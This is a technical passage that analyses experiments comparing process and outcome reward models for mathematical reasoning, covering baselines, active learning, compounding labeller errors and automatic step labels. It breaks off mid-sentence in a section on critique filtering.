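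The size of the PRM's advantage depends on the ORM used as the baseline. Lightman and colleagues were unsure which baseline was fairer. They considered outcome labels from the large PRM more relevant but acknowledged that final-answer checking is more clearly outcome supervision.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues for using the large PRM's outcome labels because final-answer checking accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. According to the paper, MATH arguably overstates this weakness of outcome supervision, and the large PRM's labels better represent fields where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right result. These labels also make the experiment cleaner. When the same model labels the data for both the PRM and the ORM, using the same threshold, the two differ mainly in whether their labels give the position of the first error. If the ORM is trained on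 final-answer labels instead, the PRM has two advantages at once, because its labels give the position of the error and also come from a different judge of what counts as an error.

The argument for using final-answer labels is that a team could get them without step labels. The large PRM learned from human step labels, and its outcome label summarizes its step judgments. A builder who had such a model would already have used process supervision and would have little reason to discard the positions of the errors. The large PRM's labels are therefore an artificial baseline for the pipeline question, because they give outcome supervision a benefit it could not have had without process supervision.

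The two baselines also differ on solutions that contain at least one wrong step but end with the right answer. Lee and colleagues found that these make up 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench. Some reach the right answer by luck, and in others the model corrects its mistake. A final-answer check marks them all as correct, while the large PRM's rule would fail every one in which the PRM detected the wrong step. Lee and colleagues also found that ORMs did better than PRMs when tested on these solutions alone, with the final answer as the standard. Moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter base model to a 7-billion-parameter one improved the ORMs and made the PRMs worse. They suggest that the larger PRMs had learned more thoroughly to treat everything after a mistake as wrong.

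The ranking of the two ORMs in 2023 is surprising because best-of-500 grades the chosen solution by its final answer, yet the ORM trained on that standard did worse than the one trained on the large PRM's labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large PRM's better labels for spurious solutions, which reach the right answer through bad reasoning. An ORM that learns to score bad reasoning highly because it once led to the right answer will also score it highly when it leads to a wrong one.

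Another possible explanation is that the large PRM's labels are easier for a small model to predict than final-answer labels. The small model only has to imitate another network's judgment of the same text, which may be easier than judging whether the answer is right. A fourth series could have helped to separate the two explanations by counting a solution as correct only if its final answer matched and the large PRM passed every step. Compared with final-answer labels, this changes only the labels of solutions that reach the right answer. If an ORM trained this way closed the gap, the improvement would come from better labels for those solutions. The experiment had no such series, although the final-answer checks and the large PRM's labels were already available.

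The PRM wins against either baseline, but the size of its lead depends on which one is used. The narrower gap, against the ORM with labels from the large PRM, is the better measure of whether knowing the position of an error helps. For a builder deciding whether to pay for step labels, the wider gap is more relevant and has to be weighed against the cost of the labels.

Both ORMs might have been better if they had been trained differently. *AceMath* (2024) describes outcome reward models that learn to rank right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem, instead of classifying each solution separately as the 2023 ORMs did. In its largest model, with 72 billion parameters, ranking raised the average best-of-8 score on seven sets of problems from 68.66% to 69.53%. The improvement is small, and a similar change might also help a PRM, but it shows that the choice of training method can weaken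 the ORM baseline.

### The active-learning test

The large-scale PRM had also benefited from active learning, and Lightman and colleagues used the small models to estimate how much. They first trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem. They then used it to score 1,000 new solutions per problem and chose N of them for labelling. Of the chosen solutions, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring ones that remained, right or wrong. The large PRM labelled the chosen solutions, and the team trained a new small PRM on those labels.

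With N = 10, for instance, the rule takes the eight most convincing wrong answers to a problem and then the two most convincing solutions among the remaining 992. If the selector ranks solutions well, those two will often be right. Including them keeps the dataset from consisting almost entirely of wrong answers, although if the generator never solves a problem, all ten will be wrong.

"Convincing" is relative here, because the rule selects the highest-scoring solutions however low their scores are. The same was true of the human data collection. For example, the annotated solution to the greatest-common-factor problem came from the ninth round, and the PRM used at the time scored it at about 1%.

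### Where the factor of 2.6 comes from

The team plotted the share of problems solved against the number of labelled solutions per problem, with and without active learning, and fitted a line to each set of points. They estimated from the slopes that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. At that ratio, ten selected solutions per problem would be about as useful as 26 uniformly sampled ones.

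The figure is rougher than it looks. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that each step to the right multiplies the amount of data. Suppose that the score with uniform sampling follows a line in the logarithm of n, the number of solutions per problem:

**score = a + b × log(n)**

If every selected solution is worth 2.6 ordinary ones, n becomes 2.6n, and the line with active learning is

**score = a + b × log(2.6) + b × log(n)**

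This line is higher but has the same slope. If the two slopes differ, the saving grows or shrinks as the dataset gets larger. The published estimate is best treated as a typical value over the tested range of 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

The comparison between active learning and uniform sampling also counts only labels. Uniform sampling at ten solutions per problem requires the generator to write ten solutions, while active learning requires it to write 1,000 and the selector to score them all. The extra computation is usually worthwhile when people do the labelling, since their time costs much more, but the saving could be considerably smaller when a model does it.

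At the largest size, 200 selected solutions per problem (N = 200), the PRM did slightly worse than the fitted line predicted. Lightman and colleagues suspect that the selected solutions lacked diversity, since 200 is a large part of a pool of 1,000. The rule also becomes less selective as N grows. For a problem that the generator solves half the time, the pool has about 500 wrong solutions. The rule takes the top eight of them (1.6%) at N = 10, but the top 160 (32%) at N = 200. At N = 1,000 it would take the whole pool, so active learning would be the same as uniform sampling. For easy problems, which the generator solves more than 84% of the time, the pool has fewer than 160 wrong solutions. That is too few for N = 200, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose the rest.

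### Retraining the selector

The selector in this test had seen only one solution to each problem, so it was presumably a weak judge. Lightman and colleagues tried to improve it by retraining it as labels accumulated. Training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those trained with a fixed selector. They still expected some form of retraining to help but said they had no concrete evidence for this.

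This matters for the large-scale experiment because the team retrained the PRM between rounds of human labelling. The small-scale test supports showing annotators convincing wrong answers, but not the repeated retraining, which may or may not have helped with large models.

A constantly changing selector can work under other selection rules. In Duan and colleagues' active-learning method, the PRM being trained selects the solutions, so the selector changes with every update. But their rule selects solutions for which the PRM's predictions are uncertain, whereas the 2023 rule selects wrong answers that the PRM scores highly, so their success does not explain the earlier instability.

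### Active learning for outcome supervision

The figure with the small-scale results shows three series trained on uniform samples, one for each kind of label, and a PRM trained with active learning. It has no curves that pair active learning with either of the two kinds of outcome labels, so the experiment did not measure how active learning affects outcome supervision.

An identity shows what the missing runs would have added. If both reward models had trained on selected solutions, the gap between them would be

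**gap with selection = gap without selection + (PRM's gain from selection − ORM's gain from selection)**

The experiment measured everything on the right-hand side except the ORM's gain. Selection would leave the gap unchanged if the ORM gained as much as the PRM, and would widen it if the ORM gained nothing or got worse. The large-scale gap includes all of the PRM's gain from selection, with no ORM gain to offset it, because the ORM there was trained on uniform samples.

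The ORM may gain less from this rule for two reasons. First, the rule selects solutions by both their final answer and how convincing they look, which can train an ORM to give polished work lower scores. Second, it concentrates grading errors. Suppose 500 of 1,000 solutions are right, but the answer checker wrongly rejects 10 of them because of unusual formatting. These mistakes make up 2% of the 510 solutions marked wrong. But sound solutions tend to score highly, so if a team selects the 50 most convincing "wrong" answers, all 10 could be among them, and 20% of the selected set would be mislabelled. A labeller who reads the steps can correct these errors, whereas an ORM that uses final-answer labels is trained on them uncorrected.

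*AceMath* avoids this problem by training its ORM on wrong solutions that an existing reward model scored low. Fourteen language models wrote four solutions each to every problem, and the reward model scored them. The training set drew its right solutions from the 14 with the highest scores and its wrong solutions from the 14 with the lowest. The lowest-scoring wrong solutions are the least convincing, and so the least likely to be right answers that the checker rejected. A 7-billion-parameter ORM trained this way scored 67.41% on average, compared with 67.07% for random sampling. The 0.34-point gain suggests that cleaner labels helped slightly more than harder examples in that setting, where the labels came from an imperfect checker. It provides little evidence of how convincing wrong answers would affect an ORM whose labels came from a careful reader.

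### What the design controls

The table covers the three series trained on uniform samples, except where it mentions active learning.

| Part of the experiment | Held fixed | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | The same solutions for all three series at each dataset size | Whether another generator or subject would give the same result |
| Choice of solutions | Uniform sampling for all three | The effect of active learning on an ORM |
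| Amount of data | The number of solutions | The number of labels per solution, and their cost |
| Labeller | The large PRM for the step labels and one set of outcome labels | Its errors, which may harm one kind of label more than the other |
| Definition of an error | The 20% threshold for all labels from the large PRM | Other thresholds, and the different standard used by final-answer checking |
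| Reward models | Small base models with about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4 | Whether larger models would show the same gap |
| Training | Random variation, averaged over three runs | Two passes for PRMs and one for ORMs, and other ways to train an ORM |
| Test | Best-of-500 on the same 500 problems, graded by final answer | How often the chosen solution reaches its answer through bad reasoning |

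## Errors that a labelling model passes on unequally

In the small-scale experiment of 2023, the large PRM provided both the step labels and one set of outcome labels. Its mistakes can damage the two kinds of label unequally, which could make the comparison unfair. The large PRM was trained on step labels, and Lightman and colleagues obtained its outcome labels by combining its predictions for the steps, so a wrong prediction that spoils only one step label can reverse the label of a whole solution.

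The large PRM's training data also differed from the solutions it had to judge. It learned from the convincing wrong answers in PRM800K and then labelled ordinary samples from a much weaker generator. A weak generator's mistakes are probably cruder and easier to catch. But so few solutions in PRM800K are correct that the PRM may have learned to expect a mistake somewhere, which would make it flag mistakes in correct solutions. Its slight bias towards positive labels suggests otherwise, but Lightman and colleagues don't say which solutions they saw this bias on.

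### How step errors add up

Suppose, as an illustration, that a labelling model wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and that its errors are independent. For a false alarm rate f and a correct solution of n steps,

**chance that the solution is marked wrong = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

With ten steps, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. The error rate among step labels is much lower. Labelling stops at the first flag, so the model issues about 9.1 labels per solution on average, of which 0.18, or 2%, are wrong.

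The table also uses a miss rate for solutions that contain an error. It assumes that each wrong solution has one flawed step, about halfway through, which the model misses 30% of the time. The model judges the later steps without regard to the earlier error.

| Steps | Correct solution marked wrong | Wrong solution marked correct | Flawed step correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 28% | 67% |
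| 10 | 18% | 25% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 20% | 58% |
| 40 | 55% | 14% | 48% |

A wrong solution passes only if the model misses the flawed step and raises no false alarm on the other steps. Longer wrong solutions are therefore less likely to pass, but only because false alarms sometimes give them the right label for the wrong reason. At 40 steps, the model labels most solutions "wrong" whether or not they are correct, so the label is weak evidence of an error. It divides the odds that a solution is correct by about 4 at 10 steps but by only 1.6 at 40.

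In wrong solutions, the outcome label is more reliable than the position of the error. For ten-step solutions, the outcome label is right 75% of the time and the position 65%. Human experts also find the position harder to label. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) initially had three experts look for the first error in each solution. On MATH problems, these three agreed on 92% of the solutions finally judged correct but only 59% of the flawed ones.

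Missed errors still do more harm to an ORM when correct solutions are rare. If 100 of 1,000 ten-step solutions are correct, the model in the illustration marks 82 of them as correct, along with 225 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 82 of the ORM's 307 positive examples, about 27%, are therefore labelled correctly. The PRM learns from the same 225 wrong solutions, but only one of the ten steps in each is flawed. An ORM of the 2023 design also uses the solution's label as the training target at every token, so a wrong label affects every token.

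A false alarm rate of 2% is realistic for a fairly small model. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and tested it on the ProcessBench solutions. If we again assume independence, we can estimate a rough false alarm rate per step from their results and the average solution lengths from Zheng and colleagues.

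| Problems | Average steps in correct solutions | Correct solutions passed | Implied false alarms per step | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 95.3% | 0.9% | 53.1% |
| MATH | 6.0 | 90.1% | 1.7% | 48.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 | 87.3% | 1.6% | 35.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 7.4 | 86.1% | 2.0% | 29.8% |

The large PRM of 2023 was much bigger and probably made fewer mistakes, although its low threshold for calling a step incorrect would have added false alarms. Its solutions also had more steps. PRM800K averages almost eleven labelled steps per solution, even though labelling stops at the first error.

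Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a labelling model that misjudges one step of a solution may be more likely to misjudge the next. With a 2% false alarm rate at each of ten steps, the share of correct solutions marked wrong could range from 2%, if the false alarms all fall in the same solutions, to 20%, if no solution has more than one. The 18% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

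Lee and colleagues prove a related result that allows for some dependence between errors at different steps. When a PRM's step scores are multiplied together, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the product grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided that errors at nearby steps don't cancel out too much. This affects both the large PRM and the small one, because the 2023 test multiplied the small PRM's step scores too. Compounding could hurt the ORM through its labels and the PRM at test time. However, the theorem is about the size of the error, while best-of-N depends only on how the candidates are ranked, and the errors may leave that ranking intact if the candidates are of similar length.

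Whether compounding makes the comparison unfair depends on where outcome labels would come from in practice. Without an answer key, a person also has to check every step and could raise a false alarm at any of them. But the 2023 annotators had the correct final answers, and Lightman and colleagues say these sometimes helped the annotators resolve their own misunderstandings. Someone who objects to the fourth step and then sees that the answer is right has a reason to look again, whereas the large PRM's labelling rule had no such check.

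### The threshold and familiar problems

The large PRM's labels also depend on its hand-set 20% threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and it affects the two kinds of label differently. If lowering it cut the miss rate in the illustration from 30% to 20% but doubled the false alarm rate to 4%, the labels for ten-step solutions would locate the flawed step 68% of the time instead of 65%. The share of correct solutions marked wrong would rise from 18% to 34%, and the share of wrong solutions marked correct would fall from 25% to 14%.

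The lower threshold's overall effect on outcome labels depends on how hard the problems are. If half of the solutions are correct, it raises the share of wrong labels from 22% to 24%. If only 30% are correct, it lowers the share from 23% to 20%. A threshold chosen on easy problems could therefore put the ORM at a disadvantage on hard ones, and vice versa.

Zhang and colleagues show that the choice of threshold can affect results. They made rollout estimates from eight completions per step and varied how many had to succeed for the step to count as correct. Best-of-8 and error-finding results were both best when one success was enough, and got worse as the requirement rose. The test does not show which side the 20% threshold favoured, because it used rollout estimates rather than the large PRM's probabilities and included no ORMs.

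Outcome labels can use a different threshold from step labels. An experimenter could multiply the step probabilities and choose a separate threshold for the product. A labelling model could also give one verdict on the whole solution, which gives false alarms less chance to accumulate. In the 14-subject data used by Lee and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model received each solution with the reference answer and returned the number of the first bad step, or −1 if it found none.

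The large PRM had probably also trained on human labels for the problems used to train the small models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* doesn't specify which problems those were, but PRM800K covers about 12,000 of the 12,500 MATH problems, and the other 500 are the test set. If the small models trained on MATH problems outside the test set, the large PRM had almost certainly trained on labelled solutions to the same ones, about six per problem on average.

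This probably made the labels more accurate than they would have been on new problems, though it is not a leak of test problems. Outcome labels would have gained more than step labels. Halving the per-step false alarm rate from 2% to 1% makes the step labels of a correct ten-step solution one percentage point more accurate, but reduces the chance of a wrong outcome label from 18% to 10%. On unfamiliar problems, errors could compound more than they did in 2023.

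### Comparing with final-answer labels

The small PRM also beat the ORM trained on final-answer labels. The large PRM's false alarms, threshold and training history could not have affected those labels, so compounding cannot explain all of the small PRM's lead. The ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels did better than the one trained on final-answer labels, which also suggests that compounding was not severe.

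Final-answer labels, however, mark a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning led to the right answer. Zheng and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote those solutions, so the rate for OpenAI's small generator may have been different. Still, both ORMs probably learned from many wrong labels. One set of labels failed some correct solutions, and the other passed flawed ones. A PRM that beats both ORMs might therefore not beat an ORM trained on accurate labels.

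The PRM also beat the ORM in the mathematics comparison by Lee and colleagues, which used no labelling model. But their ORM was trained on the lopsided selection in PRM800K, and with the smaller of two base models it did worse than majority voting.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, come closer to an accurate outcome baseline. They took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them with errors, and used the human annotations to label each solution as flawed or sound. These labels avoid both the large PRM's errors and the final-answer check's tolerance of bad reasoning. The team then trained a model to estimate, after each step, the probability p that the solution so far contains an error. Since the training labels covered whole solutions, the team combined the estimates into one prediction:

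**predicted chance of an error = weighted average of the p values, with weights proportional to e^(p/α)**

A small α gives most of the weight to the most suspicious point in the solution. With α = 0.2, estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.87, whereas their plain average is 0.37. Training on the combined prediction can therefore teach the model where errors are, even though the labels don't give their positions.

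This outcome-trained model scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to a model trained on the step labels of the same solutions. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. On the 14-subject data, the outcome-trained model scored 46.0 and the step-trained model 49.5. The ProcessBench score is somewhat inflated because α = 0.2 was the best of several values tried on ProcessBench itself. The comparison also tested error-finding rather than best-of-N selection, and the outcome-trained model gives step scores, which an ordinary ORM does not. The comparison shows that outcome labels can contain enough information to locate errors, but the usual ORM may not extract it.

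To estimate how much spurious solutions matter, Jia, Fang and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled as correct, and the score fell by only 2.4 points. A fifth is close to the rate of faulty reasoning on MATH, so spurious solutions may have been a fairly small handicap for the final-answer ORM, though an ordinary ORM could be more sensitive to them.

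### Better credit assignment or knowledge transfer

The 2023 experiment was a form of distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs so that it acquires some of what the larger one has learned. On a typical solution, the small PRM received about ten of the large PRM's judgments, one ORM received one, and the other ORM received none. The models that received more judgments ranked higher, so part of the PRM's lead may have come from receiving more of the large model's knowledge.

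*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the label for a solution of T steps as the position of its first error, or T + 1 if there is none. A ten-step solution therefore has eleven possible labels, compared with two under outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues prefer the credit-assignment explanation, which is that the extra information helps because it gives the error's position. The distillation explanation is that it helps because it comes from a stronger model.

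The two explanations overlap, since the position of an error is part of what the large model has worked out. But if step labels help mainly by making credit assignment easier, they should still help when the labeller knows no more than the model it is training, whereas the benefit should shrink if they help mainly by transferring knowledge. This matters for oversight because people may have to supervise models that know more than they do.

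Some evidence favours credit assignment. Jia, Fang and colleagues tried several ways of combining step estimates on the same outcome labels, and the results differed. The labels contained the same information each time, so the differences must have come from how the models used it. In an earlier trial on other data, the team used the highest step estimate as the prediction for the whole solution. The model soon became, in effect, an ORM, giving almost every early step of a wrong solution an error probability near zero and raising it sharply at the last step.

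Theory also predicts an advantage for step labels when no knowledge passes from a larger model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) assumes accurate labels and derives that, for n steps, outcome supervision needs about n / ln n times as many examples as process supervision. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. This is compatible with the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, which allows a gap that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The predicted advantage depends on solutions having no redundant steps.

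A direct test would use a labeller of the same size as the student. An experimenter could train a small PRM on human labels, have it label new solutions, and then train other small models on either its step labels or its outcome labels. If the models trained on step labels still did better, transfer from a larger model could not be the reason. The new models might still learn some of what the labeller had learned from the human labels, so the experimenter should first train them on those labels too.

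Another test would equalize the number of judgments by giving the ORM ten solutions with outcome labels for every ten-step solution with step labels. Lightman and colleagues found that a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, as one would expect if the number of judgments mattered most. But they did not equalize the number of judgments, so their comparison cannot settle whether it did.

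Partial labels would allow a finer test. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a form of supervision in which the learner sees a label only at every k-th step. An experimenter could hold the number of labels per solution constant and place them either around the first error or elsewhere. If the gain comes from credit assignment, labels around the error should have a clear advantage. If placement made little difference, the gain would more likely come from the number of judgments.

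### Checks on a labelling model

**Varying the threshold** takes the least compute of these checks, because the large PRM's probabilities can be reused and only the small models need retraining. The experimenter should report the gap between the PRM and the ORM at each threshold, since a single best value could favour one of them. The best value may also change with the model. In tests by Jia, Fang and colleagues, one kind of PRM worked best with a threshold of 0.4 on one base model and 0.2 on another.

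The comparison could instead use a labelling model trained on outcomes. This model can label whole solutions directly, and it can produce step labels by scoring a solution cut off after each step. Step labels would then be derived from a model of outcomes, the reverse of the 2023 arrangement. If the PRM still outperformed the ORM, it would have done so even though the labelling model favoured the ORM.

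Zhang and colleagues tested part of this idea with a 72-billion-parameter ORM. It scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, ahead of several smaller PRMs, but passed only 58% of correct MATH solutions. At six steps per solution, this implies a false alarm rate of almost 9% per step. If an ORM beat a PRM trained on that ORM's step labels, the labels' poor quality might fully explain the result.

The large and small models of 2023 had similar designs and trained on much of the same mathematical text. A small model may easily learn to imitate a related labeller's mistakes, which is a reason to use a labelling model from another family. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that the choice of labeller matters even within one family. Their rollout estimates came from seven Qwen models, and agreement with human step labels ranged from 61%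 to 67%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses labels from more than one model, but only outcome labels. It reports training a 7-billion-parameter generator on solutions whose answers matched the consensus of other models. Accuracy on MATH problems rose by 8.5 points, compared with 10.5 when the solutions had to match the true answers. A full check would have labellers from two model families each produce both step and outcome labels, to see whether the PRM's lead stayed the same.

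A test with matched noise should start with accurate step labels, add false alarms and misses at known rates, and derive the step and outcome labels used for training from the result. Reversing 2% of each kind of label would leave out compounding. One ORM would learn from the derived outcome labels, and a second from accurate outcome labels with 2% reversed at random. The difference between them would show how much harm compounding does. Lee and colleagues have added noise to step labels, and Jia, Fang and colleagues to outcome labels, but neither team derived both kinds of label from the same faulty step labels.

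## Automatic step labels and the filters applied to them

Collecting step labels from people is slow and expensive, so many teams now generate them automatically. The quality of a process reward model (PRM) depends on how they generate the labels and which doubtful ones they discard. These choices can decide a comparison with an outcome reward model (ORM), which usually gets its labels from an answer key and so isn't affected by them.

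### Three sources of step labels

Human annotators can label each step, as they did for PRM800K, and so can a judge model, which is a model prompted to check reasoning. A rollout estimate uses repeated completions from the step and a program that checks their final answers, so neither a person nor a model has to read the step. The step is usually marked correct if at least one of eight completions reaches the correct answer.

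This rule can approve a wrong step. Xie and colleagues give the example of a solution that adds the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. It treats 481 as prime and gets 3 + 481 = 484, but 481 is 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose a model completes this solution eight times from the false step. Six completions reach 484, but in the other two the model rechecks the factors and reaches 40. Two successes are more than the rule requires, so the false step is labeled "correct". These counts are invented, but a PRM trained on rollout estimates did score this step 88.9 out of 100.

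The rule can also reject a sound step if the model is too weak to finish the problem. If each completion independently reaches the right answer with probability q, then

**chance that the step passes = 1 − (1 − q)⁸**

On an easy problem, q might be 90% after a sound step and 10% after a wrong one, since the model sometimes corrects the mistake. The sound step passes almost every time, but the wrong one also passes 57% of the time. On a hard problem, q might be 5% after a sound step and 1% after a wrong one. The sound step then passes only 34% of the time, and the wrong one 8%. Rollout estimates therefore tend to be too lenient on easy problems and too harsh on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rollouts measuring the chance of success from a step rather than whether the step is correct.

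### The three sources compared

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label and testing how well the models found the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
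| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollout estimates | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Rollout estimates (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

Only the two datasets of 860,000 contain the same solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the steps for one of them, and models from the Qwen2.5-Math series wrote the completions for the other. The PRM trained on the judge's labels led by an average of 6.4 points, which is therefore a fair measure of the difference in labels. But the PRM trained on rollouts did much better on GSM8K and much worse on the two sets of olympiad problems, which is roughly the pattern the formula predicts. On OlympiadBench, it passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 97.1%.

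The human labels are for different solutions, written by another generator for different problems and selected because they were convincing and wrong. A PRM trained on them gets many examples of first errors, which may partly explain why it located more errors than the judge-trained PRM on all four sets but accepted fewer of the correct solutions. The sample sizes are also hard to compare, because PRM800K has far fewer than 264,000 solutions and a "sample" there is presumably not always a separate solution.

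A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of rollout estimates, scored 11.2 points lower than one trained on the team's own rollouts, even though both sets of labels come from the same basic method. The two datasets differ in size, in their solutions and in the models that wrote the completions. Such differences could also account for the 10-point lead of human labels over the judge model. The human labels may well be better, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

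A PRM's score also doesn't measure label quality directly. When prompted to find errors, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, almost 15 points more than the small PRM trained on its labels, so the PRM didn't learn to detect everything the judge could. The ranking also depends on the test. The PRMs trained on human, judge and rollout labels rank in the opposite order on best-of-8.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

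Consensus filtering keeps only the labels on which two imperfect sources agree, and it removes errors to the extent that the sources make different mistakes. Suppose two sources label solutions as flawed or sound, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the solutions, and only 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every solution, and 10% of the labels are still wrong.

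Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge model and the rollout estimates agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. At this scale, the rollouts added little to the judge's accuracy. The filter saved training time but not labelling time, because the team had to label every solution with both methods before discarding any.

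The team then filtered a pool of 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and reached an average of 73.5 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, compared with 56.5 for human labels. A large set of filtered automatic labels can apparently produce a better error-finder than PRM800K, but the dataset was also larger and contained different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

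Filtering also affected which form of label worked better. A rollout estimate can serve as a yes-or-no label or as a fraction, such as 3/8. The two forms did about equally well on the unfiltered data, but yes-or-no labels were clearly better on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had masked the difference. A step can be sound even if only three of eight completions from it succeed, and labelling it 0.375 blurs the distinction between sound and unsound steps that the PRM has to learn.

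To catch false steps that a completion later corrects, Xie and colleagues have a judge model read each successful completion. If the judge decides that the completion explicitly corrects the step under evaluation, it no longer counts as a success for that step. In the prime-factor example, this would rule out both completions that reached 40, leaving no successes among the eight, and the false step would be labelled "incorrect". With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human step labels rose from 61–67% to 67–69%, depending on which model wrote the completions.

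With 128,000 solutions, that seemingly small improvement raised the average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. The team then used the PRM's own scores to revise its training labels. Wherever the score for a step differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score and started training again. Three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 raised the average to 57.4.

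Letting a model correct its own labels is risky because it may confirm its own mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that little noise remains after the first correction, so a label the model strongly disagrees with is probably wrong. But by their own figures, about three in ten corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones, which makes the low noise doubtful. The training labels may be cleaner than this suggests, because the human-labelled test set may be harder than the training data. Either way, the gain on ProcessBench, which has human reference labels, shows that the revisions helped on balance.

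Even so, rollout labels can be so noisy that a PRM does better without them. Jia, Fang and colleagues took the solutions in Math-Shepherd, discarded the step labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. They trained a model to infer the position of errors from these outcome labels, using the weighted average described earlier. This model scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained on the rollout labels from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 37.6 and 21.8.

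Rollout estimates and outcome labels depend on the same answer key, so the extra computation for rollouts seems to have produced step labels that were worse than none. But the training method also differed, and a better method can get better results from rollout labels. PQM, which learns to rank steps instead of classifying them, reached 38.1 with the 7-billion-parameter model. An experimenter who found that an ordinary PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did worse than an outcome-trained model would have learned little about accurate process supervision.

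### Four reward models across 14 subjects

A filter biases a comparison when it treats the two sides differently. This happened in the multi-subject study by Lee and colleagues, which compared discriminative and generative reward models, each in an outcome version and a process version. A discriminative reward model outputs a score directly. A generative one writes a critique and then gives a verdict, and its score is the probability of a favourable verdict, averaged over several critiques.

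In mathematics, all four models trained on PRM800K. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and the generative models beat both, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM. The ORM labels came from the same human judgments as the PRM labels, not from final answers. A solution counted as correct only if people had approved every step.

For the wider comparison, Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions in 14 subject groups, including law, health and engineering. The training data had 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions. The ORMs' labels came from the answer key, while the PRMs' step labels came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in best-of-16, using 14-billion-parameter reward models and solutions from five generators.

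| Generator | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The two discriminative models were never more than a point apart, so the PRM's lead in mathematics disappeared. The generative ORM scored highest with every generator, beating the next best model by 2.0 to 4.5 points. The generative PRM scored lowest of the four with three generators, but it beat both discriminative models on solutions from Gemma and the larger Llama.

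The generative ORM also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat the generative PRM when the solutions came from one generator and roughly tied with it when they came from another.

The generative ORM's success is weaker evidence for outcome supervision than its name suggests, because the model also learns to examine steps. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the training critiques for both generative models, and the instructions for the ORM's critiques also asked for a step-by-step check. The ORM differs from the generative PRM mainly in two ways. It gives one verdict on the whole solution and does not have to stop at the first error, and its training critiques had to pass an easier filter.

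The comparison with the discriminative models is also unequal in computation. The generative ORM took 0.0571 seconds per solution, over a hundred times as long as a discriminative model. The difference doesn't matter for judging which reward model selects best regardless of computation, but a developer with a fixed computing budget could use the extra time for more candidate solutions or a larger discriminative model.

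### How the filter changed the training data

QwQ-32B wrote four critiques of each training solution. Lee and colleagues kept a critique for the generative ORM if its verdict matched the answer key. For the generative PRM, its verdicts had to match the step labels at every step up to the first error. They also removed critiques that were too long or that a program could not read, and balanced the numbers of favourable and unfavourable verdicts. This left 171,780 critiques for the ORM (51% of those written) and 94,156 for the PRM (28%).

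The stricter rule is harder on long solutions. If a critique disagrees with the label at each step with probability d, independently, then for a solution with n labelled steps

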